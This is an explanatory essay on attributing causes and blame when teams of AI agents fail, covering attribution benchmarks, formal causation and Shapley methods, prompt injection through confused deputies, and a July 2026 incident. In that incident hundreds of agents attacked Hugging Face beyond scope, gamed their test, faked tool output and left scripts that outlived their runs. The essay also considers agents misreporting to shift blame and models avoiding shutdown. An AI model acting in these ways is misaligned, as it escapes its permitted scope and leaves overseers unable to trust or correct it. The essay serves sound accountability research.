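An elaborate procedure with a 2024 model and a simple prompt with a 2026 model now score about the same. However, the two simple tests of Opus 5 differ by 32 points in how often it identified the agent at fault in long logs. The prompts differed, and the samples were small. Zheng and colleagues' scores for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests they tested 28 logs. A score of 10 out of 28 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 54 per cent, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

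*CatchBench* (2026) also finds that current models miss the decisive step about half the time. GPT-5.5 found it in 45.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent in repeated tests.

Some models may have more information about the error than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of small models as they processed the logs. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, the probe identified the faulty step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, while the model's answer was right in 12.7 per cent. The probe had an advantage over the model because it was trained on labelled logs. It may have learned to recognise what a faulty step usually looks like without detecting why the task failed.

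### Is there one step to find?

In the example of the chairs, two corrections would each save the task, and the researcher gets the blame only because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account each agent's job. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, they blame that agent. By their rule, the planner is at fault at step 6, because until then it could still have saved the task.

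Both answers are reasonable, depending on the goal. An engineer should repair the researcher to get fewer wrong prices, or the planner to catch the ones that occur. Scores from the two benchmarks are also hard to compare because they use different rules. A strict test of inevitability would be difficult to apply too, since a model chooses its words partly at random and a later agent might always notice the problem by luck.

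Sometimes no single correction would fix the failure. Suppose the accountant had also forgotten the delivery charge and answered £540. Correcting only the price gives £480, and correcting only the delivery gives £560, so neither mistake is decisive under the original definition. Wang and colleagues choose the correction that reduces the failure most, which here would be the price. In a real log they analysed, one agent returned incomplete information about a programming language, a second passed it on, and a third invented a solution. They judged that correcting either of the first two would have only partly solved the problem, and they blamed the third.

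Other researchers allow more than one answer or none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) labels several errors in a run and records whether the agent recovered from each. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure. Its annotators also set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Who&When's guidelines would have required annotators to blame an agent for those too. Whether an earlier mistake or a missed check is the real cause is partly a question for the general theory of causation.

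### The experiment that researchers seldom run

Most studies don't run the experiment that the definition describes. The experts who labelled Who&When imagined what a correction would have done, and Liao and colleagues have a model predict it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model classified a single paper as restoring a run partway through and continuing the same agent, and the other classified three that way.

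A single successful re-run is only weak evidence that a correction helped. Suppose the team would succeed in 90 per cent of runs with the correction and 40 per cent without it. One success after the correction then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25. An investigator needs many runs from the same point, both with and without the correction.

Restoring that point exactly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one using a fixed program instead of a model. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they differed in 20 of the 24. The runs differed because the saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence, so different tool calls failed.

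Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position as well made all 24 match the original. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but the researchers did not measure how they would affect a real model.

*ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, so the labels don't depend on guesswork. But inserted errors can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to their role in the failure.

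Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-counting classifier picked out every inserted error in 311 runs of one text-game agent. The classifier read one step at a time, so it could not have been checking the steps against one another. In nearly all these runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error, a side effect of how the builders inserted it.

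Models trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without that training scored below 60 per cent on the original runs and lost at most 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports near-maximum scores on Who&When Pro's single-agent runs, which cues like these may partly explain.

Scoring rules can also mislead. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct lists, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent.

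### Do the results carry over to deliberate harm?

These benchmarks measure how well a model finds mistakes. They do not test agents that knowingly do harm and conceal it, and there are several reasons to doubt that the scores would carry over to such agents.

Even switching from inserted to natural errors can change which method ranks higher. On a benchmark called AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that their word-counting classifier located 65.7 per cent of inserted errors and 20.0 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1 per cent of inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of natural ones. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Still, a method's high score on one kind of failure is poor evidence of how well it will do on another.

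Deliberate harm may not make the task fail. Suppose the researcher finds the right price and also copies the customer's address to an outside server. The team answers £500, so Z is 0 and there is no decisive error. An investigator could redefine failure to include the leak and then ask which step caused it, but only after somebody had noticed the leak.

Misreporting is a more serious problem, because many of these methods rely on what agents tell one another. If the researcher knew that £45 was out of date but wrote "checked today", a model tracing the flow of information might treat the price as correct and look for the error elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' rule is sensible for repairing a team of honest agents, but it may let a dishonest agent shift the blame for an error to a careless reviewer that missed it.

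Complete traces should help here, because an investigator could compare the researcher's report with the page it opened. But models do not always use such evidence well, as METR found with its AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation.

Some deliberate harm could be easier to find than an honest mistake. For example, a model can check whether an agent deleted files without permission, even if it doesn't know why the task failed. Sun and colleagues use this kind of check to find agents that exceed their authority, but they tested it only on ordinary failures. It would miss an agent that did harm within its permissions, such as a research agent that deliberately chose the wrong price.

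An operator could use these tools to decide which parts of a transcript to read first, but the tools are too unreliable to assign blame on their own. Wang and colleagues present DCFA as an aid to human analysis and warn against using it to hold anyone accountable automatically. Even at 70 per cent accuracy, a tool would name the wrong agent in three failures out of ten, and a dishonest agent might be able to influence which failures it gets wrong.

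## When several agents contributed, which one caused the harm?

Lawyers commonly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. The decisive error in a failed team's log is a but-for cause, because the task would have succeeded if that error had been corrected. The test works well when every contribution was necessary, as with the lost customer records, but it fails in two common situations.

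Redundancy can make it hard to identify which agent caused a harm. Suppose a company lets its agents run a destructive command only if at least two of three agents, A, B and C, approve it. If A and B approve and C refuses, both approvals are but-for causes, because withdrawing either would have stopped the command. If all three approve, no single approval is a but-for cause, because the command would still have run without it, although together the approvals caused the harm.

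The test also fails when a backup would have produced the same result. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It may be common among AI agents, since many copies often work on the same task. In the July 2026 attack, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, but with hundreds of agents on the same test, another might well have found them soon afterwards.

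### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles both situations. An actual cause is a cause of one particular outcome, such as this fire, rather than of fires in general. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the third and simplest version.

The definition requires a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. In the approval example, the variables A, B and C are each 1 if that agent approves and 0 if it refuses. Factors outside the model determine how the agents vote. The variable R is 1 if the command runs, and one equation determines it:

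R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and otherwise R = 0

To find out what would have happened if A had refused, an investigator sets A to 0, leaves everything else alone and solves the equations again. This is called an intervention.

A set of acts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The acts and the outcome really happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if those acts had been different and certain other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had.
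3. No smaller set of these acts meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that the investigator may hold parts of the situation fixed as they really were. The third removes irrelevant acts. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

If all three agents approve, changing A's vote leaves two approvals, which are still enough to run the command. Holding the other votes fixed doesn't change this, so A's approval is not a cause by itself. Changing both A's and B's votes stops the command, so those two approvals together are a cause, as is each of the other two pairs. Halpern calls each approval "part of a cause". If only A and B approve, each approval is a cause by itself.

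The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 let the investigator suppose that other variables had different values, for example that B had refused, so each of the three approvals is a cause by itself. But this freedom can also produce false causes. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version added a restriction that excludes this case. The 2015 version doesn't need the restriction, because the investigator can hold other variables only at their actual values.

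Halpern says that the most one can show is that a definition is useful, and does not claim to have proved any version right. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that researchers still have no universal definition and that some argue for using several.

### Two deletions a second apart

Now suppose no approval is needed. At 02:14:08, agent A sends a command to delete the customer records, and agent B sends the same command a second later. Neither command is a but-for cause of the loss, because the other would have deleted the records anyway.

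A model that includes only the two commands and the loss treats the agents alike, so the two commands together are the cause. To represent the order of events, the investigator can add a variable for whether each command actually deleted anything, as Halpern and Pearl did for the rocks:

- A's command deletes the records if A sends it.
- B's command deletes the records if B sends it and A's has not already deleted them.
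- The records are lost if either command deletes them.

B's command deleted nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and supposes that A had not sent its command, the records survive, so A's command is an actual cause. If B had not sent its command, A's would still have deleted the records, whatever else the investigator held fixed. B's command is therefore neither a cause nor part of one.

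Which agent caused the harm depends only on which command took effect first. Timestamps from the agents' own machines would be unreliable evidence of the order if each clock could be off by half a second or more. The database's replies would be better evidence, since agent A's transcript should show that the records were deleted and agent B's should show that there was nothing to delete.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

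An act either is or is not a cause under these definitions, which leaves no way to distinguish a narrow vote from a landslide. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure called the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's act decisive. An act that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

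If all three agents approve the destructive command, one other agent would have to refuse before A's approval became decisive, so A's responsibility is 1/2, as is B's and C's. If only A and B approve, each has a responsibility of 1. These numbers measure how close each act came to being decisive. They are not shares of the harm, since they add up to 1.5 when three agents approve and to 2 when two do. A value of 1/2 means that correcting one agent would not have prevented the harm.

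Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But under this measure, C's approval halves the responsibility of A and B, which is odd because both would have acted the same way without it.

The measure also assumes that the investigator knows all the relevant facts, which the agent may not have known when it acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the agent's average responsibility over the situations it considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose A approves the command and thinks that B and C will each approve with a probability of 50 per cent, independently of each other:

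| Others who approve | Probability | A's responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| One | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A's degree of blame is the sum of the products, 0.625.

Blame and responsibility can differ greatly. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, agent B had no responsibility for the lost records, because its command arrived a second too late. If it had thought there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would delete them, its degree of blame would be 0.9.

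An investigator also has to decide whose beliefs to use when assigning blame. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, the doctor's blame for a death is 0 given what the doctor believed, but may be close to 1 given what a competent doctor would have known. The planning agent that mistook the live database for a test copy raises the same question. Its transcript may show what it believed, but the investigator needs another standard for what it should have checked.

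Neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or for what else it could have done. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a moral judgement requires both.

### Dividing the harm among the agents

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the usual way to divide blame into shares that add up to the whole harm. It averages each agent's blame over every order in which the three approvals could arrive. In each order, all the blame goes to the agent whose approval makes the command run, which is always the second to approve. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3. If only A and B approve, each gets 1/2 and C gets nothing.

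The general formula adds up what agent *i* contributes to every group *S* of the other agents:

share of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of agents, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v*(*S*) is 1 if that group's approvals are enough to run the command and 0 if they are not. Adding A's approval changes the outcome only when the group is B alone or C alone. Each of these groups has a weight of 1/6, so the total is again 1/3.

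Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared the Shapley value with other methods for teams that make a series of decisions. They started from the gap between the team's result and the best it could have achieved, and asked how much of that gap each group of agents could have closed by acting differently. Applied to the approval example, four of the methods give these results:

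| Method | Each agent, if three approve | Each approver, if two approve |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 4/21 | 3/7 |

Marginal contribution measures the harm an agent could have prevented by itself, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test. If an action needs approval from two of three agents, this method assigns no blame when all three approve, and a total of twice the actual harm when only two do. The Banzhaf index averages an agent's marginal contribution over all possible groups, giving each group the same weight, and it assigns a total of one and a half times the harm when all three approve. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues devised, never assigns more than the whole harm but usually leaves some of it unassigned.

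They devised it because the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for acting better. Suppose a careless planning agent causes £3,000 of damage a month, and a reviewing agent can prevent all of it with checks that cost £2,000. The checks are worthwhile, but if the planner were careful, no checks would be needed and nothing would be lost. If the reviewer does the checks, neither agent can reduce the loss alone, but together they could save £2,000, so the Shapley value assigns each £1,000 of the blame. If the reviewer does no checks, it assigns £2,500 to the planner and only £500 to the reviewer. The reviewer's blame doubles when it does the right thing because the calculation includes what it could have saved by skipping the checks if the planner had been careful.

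The same thing happened in a simulation in which one agent steered across a grid and another could override its moves at a penalty. The second agent did not get the least blame under the Shapley value when it responded best to its partner's actual mistakes. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this problem if it also assigns exactly the whole loss, blames equal contributors equally and assigns nothing to agents that made no difference. The Shapley value therefore makes more sense for dividing the bill for the damage than for deciding which agent to retrain.

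They also considered what to do when the investigator is unsure how an agent tends to behave. In their experiments, using the best estimate of an agent's behaviour usually assigned it too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Alternatively, the investigator can give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This leaves more of the loss unassigned but protects agents from excessive blame, a property the paper calls Blackstone consistency, after the jurist's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

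Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop 20 per cent of the time, and car 2 would have failed 60 per cent of the time. With both braking, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are:

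car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 gets more of the responsibility because it would have been more likely to prevent the crash by braking. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 12 per cent risk of a crash was unavoidable.

### Agents that react to one another

In the examples so far, each agent's choice stays the same when the investigator changes another's, but real agents read messages and adapt. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem in a standard mathematical model of agents that act step by step and each see only part of their environment.

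One of their examples involves a bodyguard who can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death. A security agent that can protect only one of two servers would be in the same position if an attacker were watching it.

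Triantafyllou and colleagues propose counting an act as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined case as in reality. They also require every change in the imagined case to be necessary. Under their definition, the poisoning is the only cause.

They also found a flaw in the degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons the water, but would have done it a minute later if not then. Saving the victim would have required changing two of the assassin's choices, so the assassin's responsibility is only 1/2. An assassin who would have tried just once has a responsibility of 1. By the same logic, an agent that would have kept trying to delete the records would be less responsible than one that would have given up. The revised measure does not count an agent's own later attempts in its favour, so it gives both assassins a responsibility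 of 1.

To see how much these problems matter, the researchers simulated 250 games of Goofspiel, a card game, with two teams of two bidding for prizes. In the six-card version, the two agents under study made a total of 12 choices. By the researchers' standard, the but-for definition wrongly counted at least three of these choices as parts of causes in most games, and the 2015 definition wrongly counted at least two. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. Even a simple scoreless draw had 19 combinations of causes and background conditions.

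A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), separates the ways in which one act can affect the outcome. In its simulated hospital, an AI recommended treatments and a clinician could overrule it. In one case where treatment failed, the researchers estimated that it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at the tenth step. They attributed 45.6 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. An investigator could use a similar calculation to find out whether a bad message caused harm directly or mainly through other agents' reactions.

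### Does the answer depend on the investigator's model?

Critics object that two investigators can agree on every logged event and still name different causes because they chose different variables. Suppose the approval system runs the command as soon as it receives two approvals, and C's approval arrives after A's and B's. In the simple model, all three approvals are parts of causes. If the investigator adds variables for which approvals triggered the command, the case resembles the two deletions, so A's and B's approvals are causes and C's is not part of any cause.

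Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage, because the variables show which details of the mechanism matter to the question. For software, the investigator can often justify the choice of model by reading the code. The simple model is right if the approval system waits for all three votes before counting them, but the detailed model is more accurate if the system acts on the second approval. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the definition to frameworks that don't use structural equations, but investigators using these frameworks still have to decide which facts may be held fixed.

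A related objection is that causal judgements depend on what is normal. If any of 1,000 agents could have cancelled the command, each one's failure to do so is a but-for cause of the harm, but most people would blame only an agent whose job was to check such commands. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone cannot capture such judgements, and added a theory of what normally happens. In a later version, the investigator ignores imagined situations that are less normal than what happened. It would be abnormal for a calendar agent to cancel a database command but normal for the agent assigned to review it, so only the reviewer's failure counts as a cause.

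Considering normality makes the answer depend on a view about what agents are supposed to do, even though the question looked purely factual. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, replies that normality is well known to influence how people identify causes. A company can make the judgement less arbitrary by writing down each agent's duties before anything goes wrong. But normality does not solve every problem. In the case of the antidote and the wine, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that adding normality left the victim's death with no cause.

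### Can logs show what would have happened?

Even a complete log records only what happened, and knowing how often an agent behaves in a certain way may not be enough to say what it would have done in a particular run. Suppose an agent approves destructive commands half the time, whether or not its instructions include a warning. Two explanations fit this equally well, each involving a hidden chance event like a coin toss:

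| Chance event | Explanation 1: no warning / warning | Explanation 2: no warning / warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Approves / approves | Approves / refuses |
| Tails | Refuses / refuses | Refuses / approves |

In the run under investigation, there was no warning and the agent approved, so the coin must have landed heads. A warning would have made no difference under explanation 1, but would have prevented the harm under explanation 2. More logs would not help distinguish the two explanations, because under both, the agent approves half the time, with or without a warning.

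Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in both their papers on counterfactuals and deal with it by making assumptions about how chance works. The 2022 paper's assumption, for example, excludes explanation 2. Such assumptions are often sensible, but the observed behaviour cannot confirm them. The 2024 paper points out that its assumption is compatible with any pattern of behaviour by the agents, which means no pattern could refute it.

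Another response is to run the agents again and measure how much a change alters the probability of harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose one step again, continues the run from there and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In the coin example, this would show that the warning has no effect on average. That is enough to decide whether to add warnings in future, but not to determine whether a warning would have prevented this particular harm.

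Replays can also mislead if the investigator counts successes carelessly. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and treats the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. Suppose the step is irrelevant and the agents succeed in 40 per cent of replays by luck. With five replacements, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, so an investigator using this method would usually blame the irrelevant step. The investigator could discover the mistake by also running replays with the original step.

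Replays also require a way to restore the environment and access to the original model, which METR did not have for most of the agents in the July attack.

### How much computation does it take?

The number of possible sets of acts doubles with each act added. If each of the roughly 700 participants in the July attack contributed one act, there would be about 10²¹⁰ sets, too many to check one by one. Halpern showed that causes are easier to compute under the 2015 definition than under the earlier ones, but even testing a single proposed cause can take impractically long in the worst case.

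The best exact method so far handles only small cases. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm proved to find every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. The algorithm starts from the outcome that did not happen and works backwards to find the combinations of variable values that could have produced it. In tests on random models, it was practical for up to 15 variables.

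Many investigations will not need a general method. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020) proved in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that, for many kinds of team plan, the time needed to compute causes, responsibility and blame grows only moderately with the plan's size. Approvals are even easier to analyze because simple formulas work for any number of agents. If *a* agents approve a command that needs *m* approvals, each approver's responsibility is 1/(*a* − *m* + 1) and its Shapley share is 1/*a*.

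For less regular cases, researchers use approximations. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) searches the most promising alternative histories first, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) estimates responsibility from random samples. An investigator could also treat the 700 participants as a few groups with different roles, such as those that searched for credentials and those that ran commands on the servers. Grouping them would make the calculation manageable, but the choice of groups could change which agents appear responsible.

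## Who answers when agents instruct, copy or replace one another?

Methods for finding causes and dividing blame start from a list of separate agents that each make their own choices. Sometimes an investigator cannot draw up that list, or finds that the agent that performed the act is only partly responsible. In the lost customer records example, the database agent sent the delete command because the planning agent told it to. A run may also pass its work to another run or leave behind a script that acts after the run has ended, and a team can produce a result that none of its members was pursuing.

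### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

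Hardy asks who is to blame. He does not fault the code that wrote the output, because that code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler had permissions from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify whose it was using. Programmers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

An AI agent that reads email with its owner's permissions is in a similar position. If a stranger's message contains hidden instructions, as in the EchoLeak flaw, the agent may carry them out using the owner's access. The security company Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), expects agents to multiply such deputies at superhuman rates. Although the stranger instigates the act and the agent performs it, the log of the system where the harm occurs may show only the owner's account. To find the instigator, an investigator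 needs the text the agent read and a record of its source.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would have one for its statistics file and would receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on. In the database example, the planning agent would have to give the database agent a capability for the database it wanted deleted. The planning agent's mistake would have been harmless if it had a capability only for the test copy, but if it had capabilities for both databases, it could still pass on the wrong one.

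### Orders on the message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 often gave one another orders. PHASEONE10841, which started the main message board, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor became a key coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, falling from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents that received its assignments often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15 to 49 per cent.

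These figures measure the successor's reach, not its share of the blame for the attack. Most of its assignments concerned ways to make cheating on the test look legitimate, and METR does not consider it a primary coordinator of the attack. METR's AI analysts classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack. They found that 25 had joined at least partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour, while most of the others apparently joined without an order.

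Many of the agents were not confused in Hardy's sense either. One reasoned that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. An order does little to excuse an agent that recognises an act as forbidden, and its compliance is evidence about how its model would behave in future.

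Sometimes the instigator pressured another agent to act. The agent KAM1196A had promised to try to bring down its own target program. Doing so would almost certainly have made it fail its task but would have given the other agents useful information. When KAM1196A tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A's chances were already ruined and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, although METR did not confirm that it went ahead. An investigator who saw only KAM1196A's commands would miss the other agent's part in the decision.

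The developer may have contributed too. A researcher mentioned to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed such requests. METR did not investigate this. If the explanation is right, removing one coordinator would do little to prevent a repeat.

### What counts as one agent?

PHASEONE10841 kept running after the handover to its successor. Later on 9 July it tested a way of faking the output of tool calls, a line of work that its successor had helped to start. The two had similar names, the same task and some of the same notes, so an investigator could easily mistake them for a single agent and attribute each one's acts to the other.

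A single run can also look like two. After a container reset, for instance, one agent no longer remembered sending some of its own messages, though the same run had posted them. If it had promised in one of those messages to leave a file alone and then changed the file after the reset, it would not have knowingly broken its promise.

Scripts can separate an act even further from the run that led to it. One message in METR's sample of 100 appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. A background script posted it when a file-archiving program ran. METR thinks the agent was probably still running and that its transcript was incomplete, but the script may have kept running after the agent stopped.

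Other agents deliberately arranged for scripts to keep running after they themselves had stopped. Agent 49903 proposed leaving a script that, after the agent submitted its answer, would detect the test's scoring program and report on it to the board. PHASEONE10841's successor later assigned agents to find volunteers. One volunteer, URI23816B, received technical help from about half a dozen others. After it submitted its answer, its script posted the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program. URI23816B caused the post in the way that someone who sets a timer causes the alarm, but the idea and much of the help came from other agents.

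No single unit suits all these cases:

| Unit | What it is good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Finding who performed an act, stopping that agent | Plans that continue in other runs |
| Model | Predicting how copies will behave, retraining | Differences in instructions and memory |
| Team | Explaining joint plans, cutting off communication | Members that did little or objected |
| Operator | Changing permissions, paying for damage | Which agent or message caused the failure |

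A sub-agent with its own transcript is a separate run, even if it exists only to carry out another agent's instructions. The agent that created it is the instigator, and the two form a small team.

Arbel and colleagues would draw an agent's boundaries around shared goals. They point out that where the boundaries are drawn also affects efforts to make AI safe. Ending a conversation shuts the agent down if each conversation has its own goals, but not if all copies of the model share the same goals, because the other copies can continue. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that define a trained network, partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues argue that this promise will not have the intended effect if the real agent is a conversation or a swarm.

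The evidence on whether the July agents shared goals is mixed. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the others, as one would expect from parts of a single larger agent. But some hesitated to do so, and some ignored requests to wait or complained that others had overwritten their work. When the right boundary is this uncertain, it is safest to record acts by run, because an investigator can group runs later but cannot easily separate runs that were recorded together.

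### Many hands and machines that learn

Sometimes an investigator knows what every run did and still cannot find one that is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, and thought it made moral responsibility for government decisions hard to assign even in principle. Philip Pettit later described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees consider both conclusions premature and attribute them mainly to the method used to assign responsibility.

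In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control or predict its behaviour. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If the machine is not a moral agent either, nobody seems to be responsible.

Critics reply that people still choose how to use such machines. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on these choices, not on the technology alone. In the database example, the company might not have predicted that the planning agent would mistake the live database for a test copy. But it could have predicted that agents sometimes make mistakes, and that a shared login with permission to delete would make some of those mistakes disastrous. This reply is stronger when the general kind of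 harm was foreseeable.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for harm caused by military robots. This would ensure that somebody answers for the harm, but it would not show that the person did anything wrong, and they might become a scapegoat.

"Responsibility gap" has a second meaning. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use it for an outcome that a group's decision procedure produces but that no single member is responsible for. Many writers call these outcomes responsibility voids. They can occur even if every member is a fully responsible person.

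### A deletion that every agent opposed

Suppose a company lets three agents delete a database only if it is a test copy, a backup exists and the owner has approved. The agents vote on each condition, and the harness deletes the database if all three conditions get a majority.

| Agent | Test copy? | Backup exists? | Owner approved? | Should the team delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
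| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rule |

Each agent opposes the deletion because it believes that one condition is not met. But every condition passes by two votes to one, so the harness deletes the database.

This is a version of the discursive dilemma, which grew out of research on courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits Kornhauser and Sager with describing the legal version in 1986, and notes that similar paradoxes appeared as early as 1922. In a case Pettit discusses in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a retrial requires either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground. When three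 people vote on each condition separately, they can reach a decision that none of them supports only if there are at least three conditions.

Pettit argues that since every member opposed the decision, none of them can be held responsible for it. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree. They hold a person responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

- **Agency.** The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
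- **Causal contribution.** The person's act was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

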